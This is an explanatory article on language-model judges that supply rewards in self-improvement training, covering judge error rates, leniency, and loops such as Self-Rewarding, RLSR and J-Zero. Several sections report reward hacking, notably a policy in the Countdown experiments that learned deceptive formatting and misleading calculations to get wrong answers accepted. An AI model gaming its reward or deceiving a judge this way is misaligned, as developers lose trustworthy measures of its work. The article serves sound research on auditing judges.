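# Language-model judges in self-improvement: lenient evaluators, reward hacking and how to audit a judge

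## What a language-model judge is and how its verdict becomes a reward

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads an answer to a question and returns a verdict on it. When the model under training grades its own answers, it is a self-judge. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to train models. For comparison, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. For training, developers turn each verdict into a reward, a number that the training method works to increase, and so try to improve a model without human labels or an answer key. A judge's mistake then changes how the model answers from that point on, rather than only putting a chatbot in the wrong place in a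 ranking.

Judges exist because many tasks have no automatic test. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples. People could grade such work, but training needs many verdicts, and Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used training method GRPO, sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. A single pass through those questions would require scoring about nine million answers.

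The evidence on how such training turns out comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, many of them preprints. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's open Qwen family. Few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### What the judge reads and returns

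*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of a language-model judge. The judge receives one or more answers, the grading criteria, an instruction to grade the answers individually or against each other, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Training mostly uses only the result, which may be an accept-or-reject decision, a score, or a preference between two answers.

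These forms do not convert reliably into one another. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when comparing the two side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Accept-or-reject verdicts are easier to turn into a score. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge for eight independent votes on each answer and use the average as the reward, so six votes in favour give 0.75. Averaging reduces chance variation between votes but does not correct an error that all eight share.

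The larger division is between judges that are given a reference answer and judges that are not. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the proposed answer, so it has to work out the right answer itself, or at least find the flaw in a wrong one. The reference-free prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) supplies a maths problem and a proposed solution, asks for an analysis, and requires a final line with a yes or a no. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds the reference answer, instructs the judge to accept only a final answer that means the same thing, and forbids it to use outside knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this kind of judge as a function of the question, the reference and the candidate answer.

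### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. The judge accepts 38 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| All answers | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 38/40 or 0.95. Its complement, the false negative rate (FNR), is 0.05. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 30/60 or 0.50, and its complement is the true negative rate (TNR), also 0.50. A judge with a high FPR is lenient.

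Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR, which is 0.45 in the example. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. A perfect grader has a J of 1. At 0 a grader's verdicts carry no information, and below 0 it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A judge that accepts everything has a perfect TPR but a J of 0, so a high TPR alone doesn't show that a judge is good.

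The pass rate is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Here it is 68%, against a true 40%, and the 28 points between them are the judge-truth gap. Rearranged slightly, a formula from Rad and colleagues connects the two:

pass rate = FPR + J × (share of answers that are correct)

In the example, the pass rate is 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.68. A rising pass rate is weak evidence of progress because a more lenient judge can also raise it. The pass rate would go from 68% to 77% if accuracy improved from 40% to 60% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, but also if accuracy stayed at 40% and the FPR rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Trusted labels are needed to tell which of the two happened.

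Without an answer key, a judge can become both more lenient and worse at recognising correct work. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested the same judges with and without a key, on questions about a family of solar-cell materials. The true share of correct answers was 20.4%. With the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and reported an accuracy of 25.2%. Without it, the model accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and reported 48.4%. By the formula above, its TPR also fell, from 0.83 to about 0.59, and J fell from 0.73 to roughly 0.13.

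Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect in a very small test in 2023. GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions, twice per question with the order of the answers swapped. It passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. The benefit looks smaller where no single answer is right. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that 11 open judges averaged 79.1% accuracy with a strong reference answer and 72.3% without one.

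Kenton and colleagues point out, however, that a developer who had trusted answers would train on those instead. Judges are therefore most useful on tasks without trusted answers, where they are also least accurate.

### Three ways to act on a verdict

The policy is the model that a developer trains or optimises. For any question, it defines a probability distribution over answers, in which some are likely and others are rare. DPO and GRPO change that distribution by updating the model's weights, while best-of-N only selects among answers sampled from it.

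In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer samples two answers to a question, the judge picks the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for human preferences, but a judge can replace the human without any change to the mathematics. For each answer, the method computes how much the log probability has risen relative to a fixed starting copy of the model. The difference d is the preferred answer's rise minus the rejected answer's. Training minimises −log σ(βd), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the policy stays tied to its starting copy. A pair gets more weight when the rejected answer has gained more than the preferred one, because the policy has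 then moved against the verdict. If the judge picked the worse answer, the policy had moved in the right direction, and the extra weight helps reverse that improvement.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works on rewards within a group. For each question the policy writes several answers, the judge gives each a reward, and the method computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

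*DeepSeekMath* assigns each answer's advantage to every token in that answer, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy. The paper used a trained reward model rather than a prompted judge, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose the 100 answers above form one group, with a reward of 1 for each acceptance and 0 for each rejection. The mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation about 0.47, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.69 and each rejected answer −1.46. Of the accepted answers, the 30 wrong ones get the same advantage as the 38 correct ones. If the judge accepts the whole group, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the policy gets no signal from that question.

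Best-of-N involves no training. The policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. With a judge that only accepts or rejects, the accepted answers tie. If the developer picks among them at random, the chance of a correct answer in the running example is 38 out of 68, or 56%. That is up from 40%, but a larger N will not raise it further. Finer scores break the ties, but they can make a large N harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the scores of correct and wrong answers as two bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, a small N helps and a large N hurts, because the top score in a big sample comes from the wider curve. The paper gives exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]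 as a rough scale for the turning point, not an exact optimum. With means one unit apart and standard deviations half a unit apart, that is about seven answers.

### Reward hacking and the two harms of a lenient judge

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted it to measure, or while doing worse at it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Later papers define it differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as models exploiting flaws in the reward signal without fulfilling the intent of the task. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is stricter and counts a policy as hacking only when its true reward has fallen below that of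 the policy it started from. A model whose pass rate climbs from 68% to 90% while its accuracy stays at 40% is hacking by the survey's definition but not by that of *Correlated Proxies*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the true reward while optimising against a proxy for it. Human labels were too expensive, so they used one large reward model as the source of the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and later fell as optimisation went on. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with a prompted judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on maths problems, using the verdicts of a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the reward. In the plain version of that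 set-up, the reward kept increasing after accuracy had started to decline.

A lenient judge can do this kind of damage even when its J is well above zero. In the GRPO example, the 60 wrong answers have an average advantage of −0.39 and the 40 correct ones +0.58. If the judge's mistakes are random, wrong answers become less likely overall and the policy improves, though more slowly than it would with a perfect judge. But suppose the 30 accepted wrong answers share a feature, such as a confident tone or a particular layout, and the judge accepts every wrong answer that has it. Then answers of that kind have an advantage of +0.69, and the policy moves towards them. The FPR of 0.50 applies only to the original mix of answers and changes as the mix does. If the accepted kind entirely replaced the rejected wrong answers while accuracy stayed at 40%, the FPR would rise to 1 and the pass rate to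 98%, and J would fall to −0.05. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can find and reproduce a judge's error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

In the other harm, the judge rewards mistakes that the policy already makes, so the policy doesn't have to discover anything new. Say the policy gets a question wrong in 90 samples out of 100, and the judge, which shares the misconception, accepts those 90 and rejects the ten correct answers. Under GRPO each wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.33 and each correct one −3.0, so training suppresses the correct answer and makes the mistake more common. If the policy is wrong in all 100 samples and the judge accepts them all, the advantages are zero and the mistake stays. A self-judge is the obvious candidate for this harm, since one model supplies both the answer and the verdict. Gupta and Joshi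 observe that when the reward comes from the policy itself, no independent source remains to expose such errors. The reward curve does little to expose them either, because the judge was already accepting at least 90% of the answers before training, which leaves almost no room for the suspicious climb that reveals the first harm.

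## Self-improvement loops that run on a judge's verdicts

A developer can train a model on a judge's verdicts once or repeatedly. In a self-improvement loop, the model trained in one round writes the answers for the next, and in many designs it also grades them. Several later loops build on the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University.

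### Self-Rewarding, step by step

The starting point was Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and a small amount of human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with ranked human answers. From this collection the team built two seed sets. One had 3,200 examples of good answers. The other had 1,630 examples of grading, each with a question, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant has rankings but no justifications, so an early fine-tuned version of the model wrote them, and the team kept only those whose scores agreed with the human ranking. Fine-tuning on both sets produced a model that could answer and grade. Each later round had five steps:

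1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed examples.
2. The current policy samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy grades each answer three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the result starts the next round.

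The grading prompt tells the judge to add up points. An answer gets one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for being useful on the basics, a fourth for clear and well-organised writing, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. No point is given explicitly for correctness. The prompt's format makes a large difference to how often the judge agrees with people. With the same early model as judge, this prompt put 65.1% of answer pairs in the order people had chosen, compared with 26.6% for a prompt that described five levels of quality. The second figure is so far below chance that many of the scores behind it were probably ties.

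The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the seed fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own verdicts only twice. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% after the seed stage to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The win rate also depends on a language model's verdicts, since GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain, since longer answers tend to get better ratings.

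In a blind comparison of answers to 50 instructions, the researchers also favoured the later versions of the model. But accuracy fell on two tests with an answer key. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it dropped from 60.3% after the seed stage to 57.7% after two rounds, and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it dropped from 35.5% to 31.9%. The researchers think the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

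The model also became a better judge, but mostly because of the human data. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Including the grading examples raised this by 13.6 points to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-judging added another 3.0 points, bringing it to 81.7%. Even then, only 43.2% of the answers the model gave full marks were the ones that people had ranked first.

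### Training the judge as well

After the seed stage, Self-Rewarding never trains the model to judge, so any improvement in judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training by having the model judge its own judgments. The policy, which starts as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer eleven times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the model compares the written judgments in pairs and picks the more accurate one in each. An Elo-style rating based on those wins identifies the best and worst judgments, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best. DPO also trains the model on the answers as before, except that when several answers score close to the top, the shortest becomes the preferred one, to stop answers from growing longer.

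The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled to correct for the advantage of long answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds. Self-Rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so judging the judgments added about four points.

It also made the judge more lenient. When two judgments of the same answer gave different scores, the model preferred the higher score 63.0% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. The answers all came from the original Llama model, so the rise reflects a more generous judge rather than better answers. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and reports that a bias towards certain positions in the prompt hindered further improvement. On 170 answer pairs that GPT-4 had ranked,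 the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 56.0% before training to 57.4% after four rounds.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses neither scores nor seed data. Its policy, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, swapping their order in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins, counting only those between answers of similar length. Each judgment also earns a reward of +1 if the winner ranks higher overall than the loser, and −1 if it ranks lower. A version of GRPO then trains the model on the answers and judgments together.

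In a few dozen training steps, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for judging, it reached only 54.5%. However, that reward measures whether the judge agrees with itself, not whether it is right. If the model always prefers the more confident of two answers, the overall ranking follows confidence, and every vote for the more confident answer earns +1. Rewards based on a majority vote among answers have a similar weakness.

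Ou and colleagues also ran Self-Rewarding on Qwen3-8B without the human seed data. The win rate was 51.3%, about a point lower than before training. This is consistent with the original experiment, where most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings.

### Judging mathematics

Self-Rewarding was weak at mathematics, where researchers later tested two changes to the method. One was to judge a solution step by step. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single score for a long solution is too coarse and inconsistent to train on. In its loop, the policy writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs, and continues from the one with the most wins. The best and worst candidates become a DPO pair. If all six tie, the search goes back a step.

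The seed stage for this loop relies heavily on outside models and data. OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 worked solutions into steps. It also wrote examples of step-by-step judging, and the team kept those that agreed with a separate grader they had trained on PRM800k, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps. This preparation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 36.1% to 51.3%. Three rounds of self-judging then raised it to 55.7%.

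All six benchmarks have answer keys, so these gains don't depend on another judge's verdicts. With a 72-billion-parameter model, step-level judging raised the average from 55.9% to 60.6% over the three rounds, while the average with ordinary Self-Rewarding fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. But two of the benchmarks are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, and the average gives them the same weight as the larger tests. Solving eight more competition problems accounts for about four-fifths of the step-level gain, and solving three fewer accounts for all of the ordinary version's decline. The smaller model gives firmer evidence on MATH, a much larger set, where its score rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with step-level judging and from 69.0% to 70.2% with ordinary Self-Rewarding.

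The other change was to freeze the judge and choose problems whose answers are easy to check. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a method also known as RLSR. A frozen copy of the policy marks each answer correct or incorrect without an answer key, and GRPO trains the policy on those marks. The judge sees only the final solution, so any explanation around it cannot influence the verdict.

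Simonds and colleagues first used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, for instance, (7 × 3) − 2 gives 19. Qwen 2.5 7B was both policy and judge, and the team tried four judging prompts. At first the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. As training continued, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted under the three less explicit prompts, using what the team describes as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Under those prompts, the judge's true-negative rate (TNR) dropped sharply and its rewards no longer tracked the true score. The judge remained reliable under the most explicit prompt, and the policy gained about 20% over its starting level, much the same as a policy trained with an exact checker.

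The team had revised the prompt several times to reduce false positives, and it used the exact checker to track the judge's TNR during training. All four prompts looked sound at first. A developer working on a task with no checker would have had little evidence that three of them were about to fail.

On integration problems, the same model kept improving even though the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. Some of the answers counted as false acceptances were correct, but the formal checker had failed them for faulty formatting. The team then had the model generate practice problems, solve them and grade the results. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, which the paper reports as an 8% improvement over the base model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead means little. Progress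 then levelled off, and the team suggests this was probably because the judge stayed the same while the policy improved.

### Replacing or updating the judge

Two loops from 2026 start from that limit. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, argue that a judge caps what the policy can learn and invites reward hacking, so they remove it. One model, the proposer, writes a question and a short hint. The policy answers the question without the hint, and the method then measures how much less likely that same answer becomes once the hint is in the prompt:

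δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, hint)]

Here P is the probability the policy gives each token, given the tokens before it. In the training data, δ averaged around 0.05, meaning the hint made each token about 5% less likely. GRPO trains the proposer to produce questions and hints with a large δ, with penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. The policy then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer over the original.

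This procedure doesn't check that the hinted answer is better. A large δ shows only that the hint changed the model's predictions, which a misleading hint can also do. Huang and colleagues keep only the half of the pairs with the smallest δ, partly because they suspect that a large δ often means the hint gave away the solution. After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose modestly, from 34.0% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8% to 43.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores are variants of one instruction-following test.

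*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge and trains it alongside the policy (the J stands for judge). A second model, the challenger, learns to write tasks on which the policy gets low scores, while the policy learns to score higher. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, rather than by its own scores. In one kind of pair, the policy's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the policy has trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from the policy's solutions to subtasks ranks above the policy's single-attempt answer to the whole task.

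These rankings are assumptions, and the team tested them by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. In the first round, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the pairs that ranked the policy over the challenger, and agreement later fell to about 66%. It agreed with only 21.1% of the subtask pairs in the first round, and agreement stayed below half until the fourth, then rose to between 70% and 80%. In Claude's view, therefore, most of the subtask pairs that the judge learned from in the first three rounds were ranked the wrong way round. The paper's explanation is that splitting up a task helps only when the policy can reliably solve the parts.

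Even so, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for ten rounds. Its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, it improved as quickly for about three rounds, then levelled off and finished at 52.7 and 16.4. Chu and colleagues present the updated judge as the main driver of sustained improvement, and the comparison supports this for the later rounds. But training with the frozen judge still produced about four-fifths of the updated judge's gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones.

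### What enters the loop from outside

J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preferences, even though the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "zero data". The other loops also depend on outside information to varying degrees. SERL needs the least because it takes only prompts from existing datasets, though its policy is a model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

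| Loop | Who judges | Frozen or changing | Outside information | How the team measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | The policy | Changes with the policy | Human answers and rankings; Claude 2 helps choose when to stop | GPT-4 as judge, answer keys, a small human comparison |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The policy, which also judges its judgments | Changes; direct training in two of four rounds | Human rankings | GPT-4 as judge |
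| Process-based, Zhang and colleagues | The policy, one step at a time | Changes with the policy | o1's judgments and labelled reasoning steps | Answer keys |
| SERL, Ou and colleagues | The policy, by comparing pairs | Changes; training rewards consistency | Prompts | Other language models as judges |
| RLSR, Simonds and colleagues | A copy of the policy, or GPT-4o | Frozen | A judging prompt refined against false positives | Exact checkers and marking by hand |
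| G-Zero, Huang and colleagues | No judge; a shift in the policy's probabilities | Changes with the policy | A list of task types and hand-written filters | Answer keys, format checks, a Qwen model as judge |
| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | A separate reward model | Changes; trains on constructed pairs | The reward model's earlier training; benchmark scores decide when to stop | Answer keys and model-judged benchmarks |

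The right-hand column limits how far the results can be compared. On open-ended tasks, almost all the evidence comes from one language model grading another that was trained on a model's verdicts or preferences. If the training judge and the benchmark judge favour the same style, a policy that moves towards that style will score higher on both the reward and the benchmark. Controlling for length deals with one such preference. Grading against an answer key avoids the problem, but open-ended tasks don't have answer keys.

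### Is judging easier than producing?

Loops in which a model grades its own work rest on the premise that it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Simonds and colleagues call this the generator-verifier gap. In Countdown, for example, four numbers, each used once, can form 7,680 expressions (24 orders × 64 choices of operation × 5 ways to place the brackets), although many are equivalent. Checking a proposed expression takes only three small calculations and confirming that it uses the right numbers. Similarly, finding an integral may take ingenuity, but checking it by differentiation is routine.

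Ou and colleagues rely on a narrower version of the premise, that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. Zhang and colleagues found in tests that scores for long mathematical solutions were less consistent than comparisons and agreed less well with people.

The best evidence for the gap is an experiment in which the judge was worse at the task than the policy. The judge, GPT-4o, solves 42% of the Integration Bee problems, while the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, already solved 50%. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the policy's score to 67%, and it was still improving when the team stopped because of the cost. Training on a judge's verdicts can therefore teach a policy to solve problems that the judge usually gets wrong, at least where an answer is easy to check.

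Where no such check exists, the advantage can almost disappear. An error rate of about 10% in each direction, as on the simpler integration problems, gives a J of around 0.8. In the solar-cell test described earlier, Qwen3-14B judged without an answer key and had a J of roughly 0.13, although it is the larger and newer model. The two tests differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an answer about a material's measured properties can't be checked by anything like differentiation, so judging it takes much the same work as producing it. Much open-ended writing falls in between, since a judge can spot missing parts or poor organisation without being able to tell whether the claims are true.

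The gap can also narrow during training. In Countdown, judging stayed just as easy in principle, but the judge lost most of its ability to reject wrong answers once the policy had learned what it would accept under three of the prompts. GPT-4o was harder to fool than Qwen 2.5 7B and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether judges will get better at detecting such tricks faster than policies get better at finding them. This may matter a lot, because Google DeepMind researchers said in 2026 that they expect current models to judge the training of the next generation.

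## Why judges accept too many wrong answers

Most language-model judges that researchers have tested are much better at recognising a correct answer than at rejecting a wrong one. The difference can be very large, and the usual check on a judge, its overall agreement with people, often fails to reveal it.

### How large the leniency is

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested language-model judges on a task with no single right answer. They gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments and asked for feedback that would help each student fix the mistakes. Each model then judged all the models' feedback, including its own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items in all. The experts counted an item as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not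 in the student's program.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate, or TPR) but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate, or TNR). Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. It was excellent at writing feedback but still accepted almost half of the invalid feedback, so skill at a task does not guarantee skill at judging it. A high rank on a chatbot leaderboard did not guarantee it either.

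The experiment covers only one kind of task, and people can disagree about whether a piece of feedback is valid. Mathematics leaves less room for dispute, but judges are lenient there too. In an appendix, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how an unnamed language-model judge graded 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the problems in MATH-500. The judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones.

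Gupta and Joshi cite this result as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, but those figures are shares of all 500 answers and understate the judge's error rates. The judge rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, which puts the FPR at 40% or more. It was probably much higher. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 52% on MATH-500 before training. If the 500 answers were about that accurate, the judge accepted roughly 70% of the wrong ones and rejected 31% of the correct ones, and its J was close to zero.

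In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), five open models judged the same answers to GSM8K problems without an answer key. Qwen3-4B wrote the answers in a format that suppressed its reasoning and held its accuracy to about 21%. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers, Qwen3-14B 57%, Qwen3-4B itself 65% and Gemma-3-12B 76%. No model had yet trained on a judge's verdicts, so the judges were this lenient before any policy had learned to exploit them.

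### Why overall agreement hides it

Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback in the Python experiment was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with the human experts about 92.5% of the time. The table compares this judge with one that has a TPR of exactly 0.96 and a TNR of exactly 0.25, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | J | Agreement if 7.5% of items are invalid | Agreement if half are invalid |
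|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Typical lenient judge | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.838 | 0.535 | 0.37 | 81.5% | 68.7% |

When few items are invalid, the judge that accepts every item has the highest agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which separates valid from invalid items best, has the lowest. The order reverses when half of the items are invalid. This matters for training because a policy can get most of its answers wrong on hard problems. A judge that looked reliable on a test set of mostly correct answers then mainly has to reject wrong ones, which is the task it does worst.

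Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran into the same problem on trivia questions. Even judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could give a model a score more than ten points away from the human one. The team recommends Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

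On the feedback data, π is about −0.04 for the judge that accepts everything, which is low enough to identify it as a bad judge. But the typical lenient judge still scores higher (0.24) than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.20), which is less lenient. Like raw agreement, π depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Reporting TPR and TNR separately avoids this dependence, and developers can also use the two rates to correct a judge's average score.

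### A judge that guesses "correct"

Thakur and colleagues also proposed a simple model of leniency. Nine language models answered 400 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and eleven language models and two string-matching rules judged the answers. All 13 judges had reference answers, and the marking was easy enough that individual human markers agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time.

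The model assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it cannot apply the marking criterion, so it guesses, and P_+ is the probability that it guesses "correct". This gives:

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

FPR = (1 − P_c) × P_+

Subtracting one from the other shows that J equals P_c. The FPR therefore depends on how often the judge has to guess and how often it accepts the answer when it does. Llama-2 70B and JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging, were about equally able, with a P_c of 0.66 and 0.68. But Llama-2 had a P_+ of 0.99 and JudgeLM only 0.19, which gives FPRs of 0.34 and 0.06. The paper estimates P_+ for eight judges, and it was above 0.5 for seven of them.

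Those judges are now old, and later ones will have different values, but it is still useful to separate a judge's ability from its lean towards acceptance. A judge with the typical rates from the Python experiment has a P_c of 0.21 and a P_+ of 0.95, so it can seldom tell whether an answer is right and nearly always accepts when it can't. In the solar-cell test described earlier, Qwen3-14B without the answer key was mostly guessing, and its P_+ of about 0.53 shows very little lean towards acceptance. A stricter instruction might help the first judge, whereas Qwen3-14B needed more information.

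Thakur and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers judges accept. They labelled the errors in 900 answers by hand and checked two of the best judges against those labels. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were not specific enough. Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%. One underspecified answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers that identify the last three. Both judges were given the full names, so a lack of facts does not explain the mistakes. The judges seem to have lacked a clear standard for how complete an answer had to be, and to have accepted answers when in doubt.

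In the model, every guess is a coin toss, independent of the answer. But real judges are often biased towards a particular kind of answer, and a policy can learn to write that kind.

### What makes a judge accept

Zhou argues that a judge without a reference answer scores whether an answer looks right, and many wrong answers do. The best evidence is that Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the GSM8K problems correctly when it isn't shown a proposed answer, but accepted 65% of the wrong answers as a judge. A lack of mathematical ability therefore can't be the main reason it accepted them.

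Results for code are similar. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and checked them with hidden tests. The judges could read the programs but not run them. Of the wrong programs, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5%, Gemma-3-12B 60.0% and Qwen3-8B 25.7%. According to Zhou, the judge found justifications for programs that were cleanly structured but wrong. A preference for its own outputs may make a self-judge more lenient, but it can't explain why Gemma accepted more of these programs than the model that wrote them did.

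A second proposed cause is anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls the judge's own reasoning towards it. Zhou tested for this by telling Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject the answer if it was unsure. A judge that really did this, and accepted only answers that matched its own, could accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its FPR would then have a ceiling:

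FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

For Qwen3-4B the ceiling is about 0.07. On wrong answers from a policy that had already trained against this judge, the measured FPR was 0.72, down from 0.89 without the extra instruction. Zhou treats the excess over the ceiling, here 0.65, as a measure of anchoring. If the judge followed the instruction, at least 2 × 0.65² = 0.84 nats of information, or 1.2 bits, passed from the proposed answer into the judge's supposedly independent one. (A bit is the information in one fair coin toss.)

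But the judge may not have followed the instruction to solve the problem first. The standard set-up allowed it 256 tokens and asked for the score before the explanation, which left little room to work out a solution. An FPR above the ceiling shows that the verdict depended on the proposed answer, but not whether the judge made a mistake in its calculation or skipped it. Either way, asking the judge to solve the problem first was not enough, although false acceptances almost disappeared when Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two.

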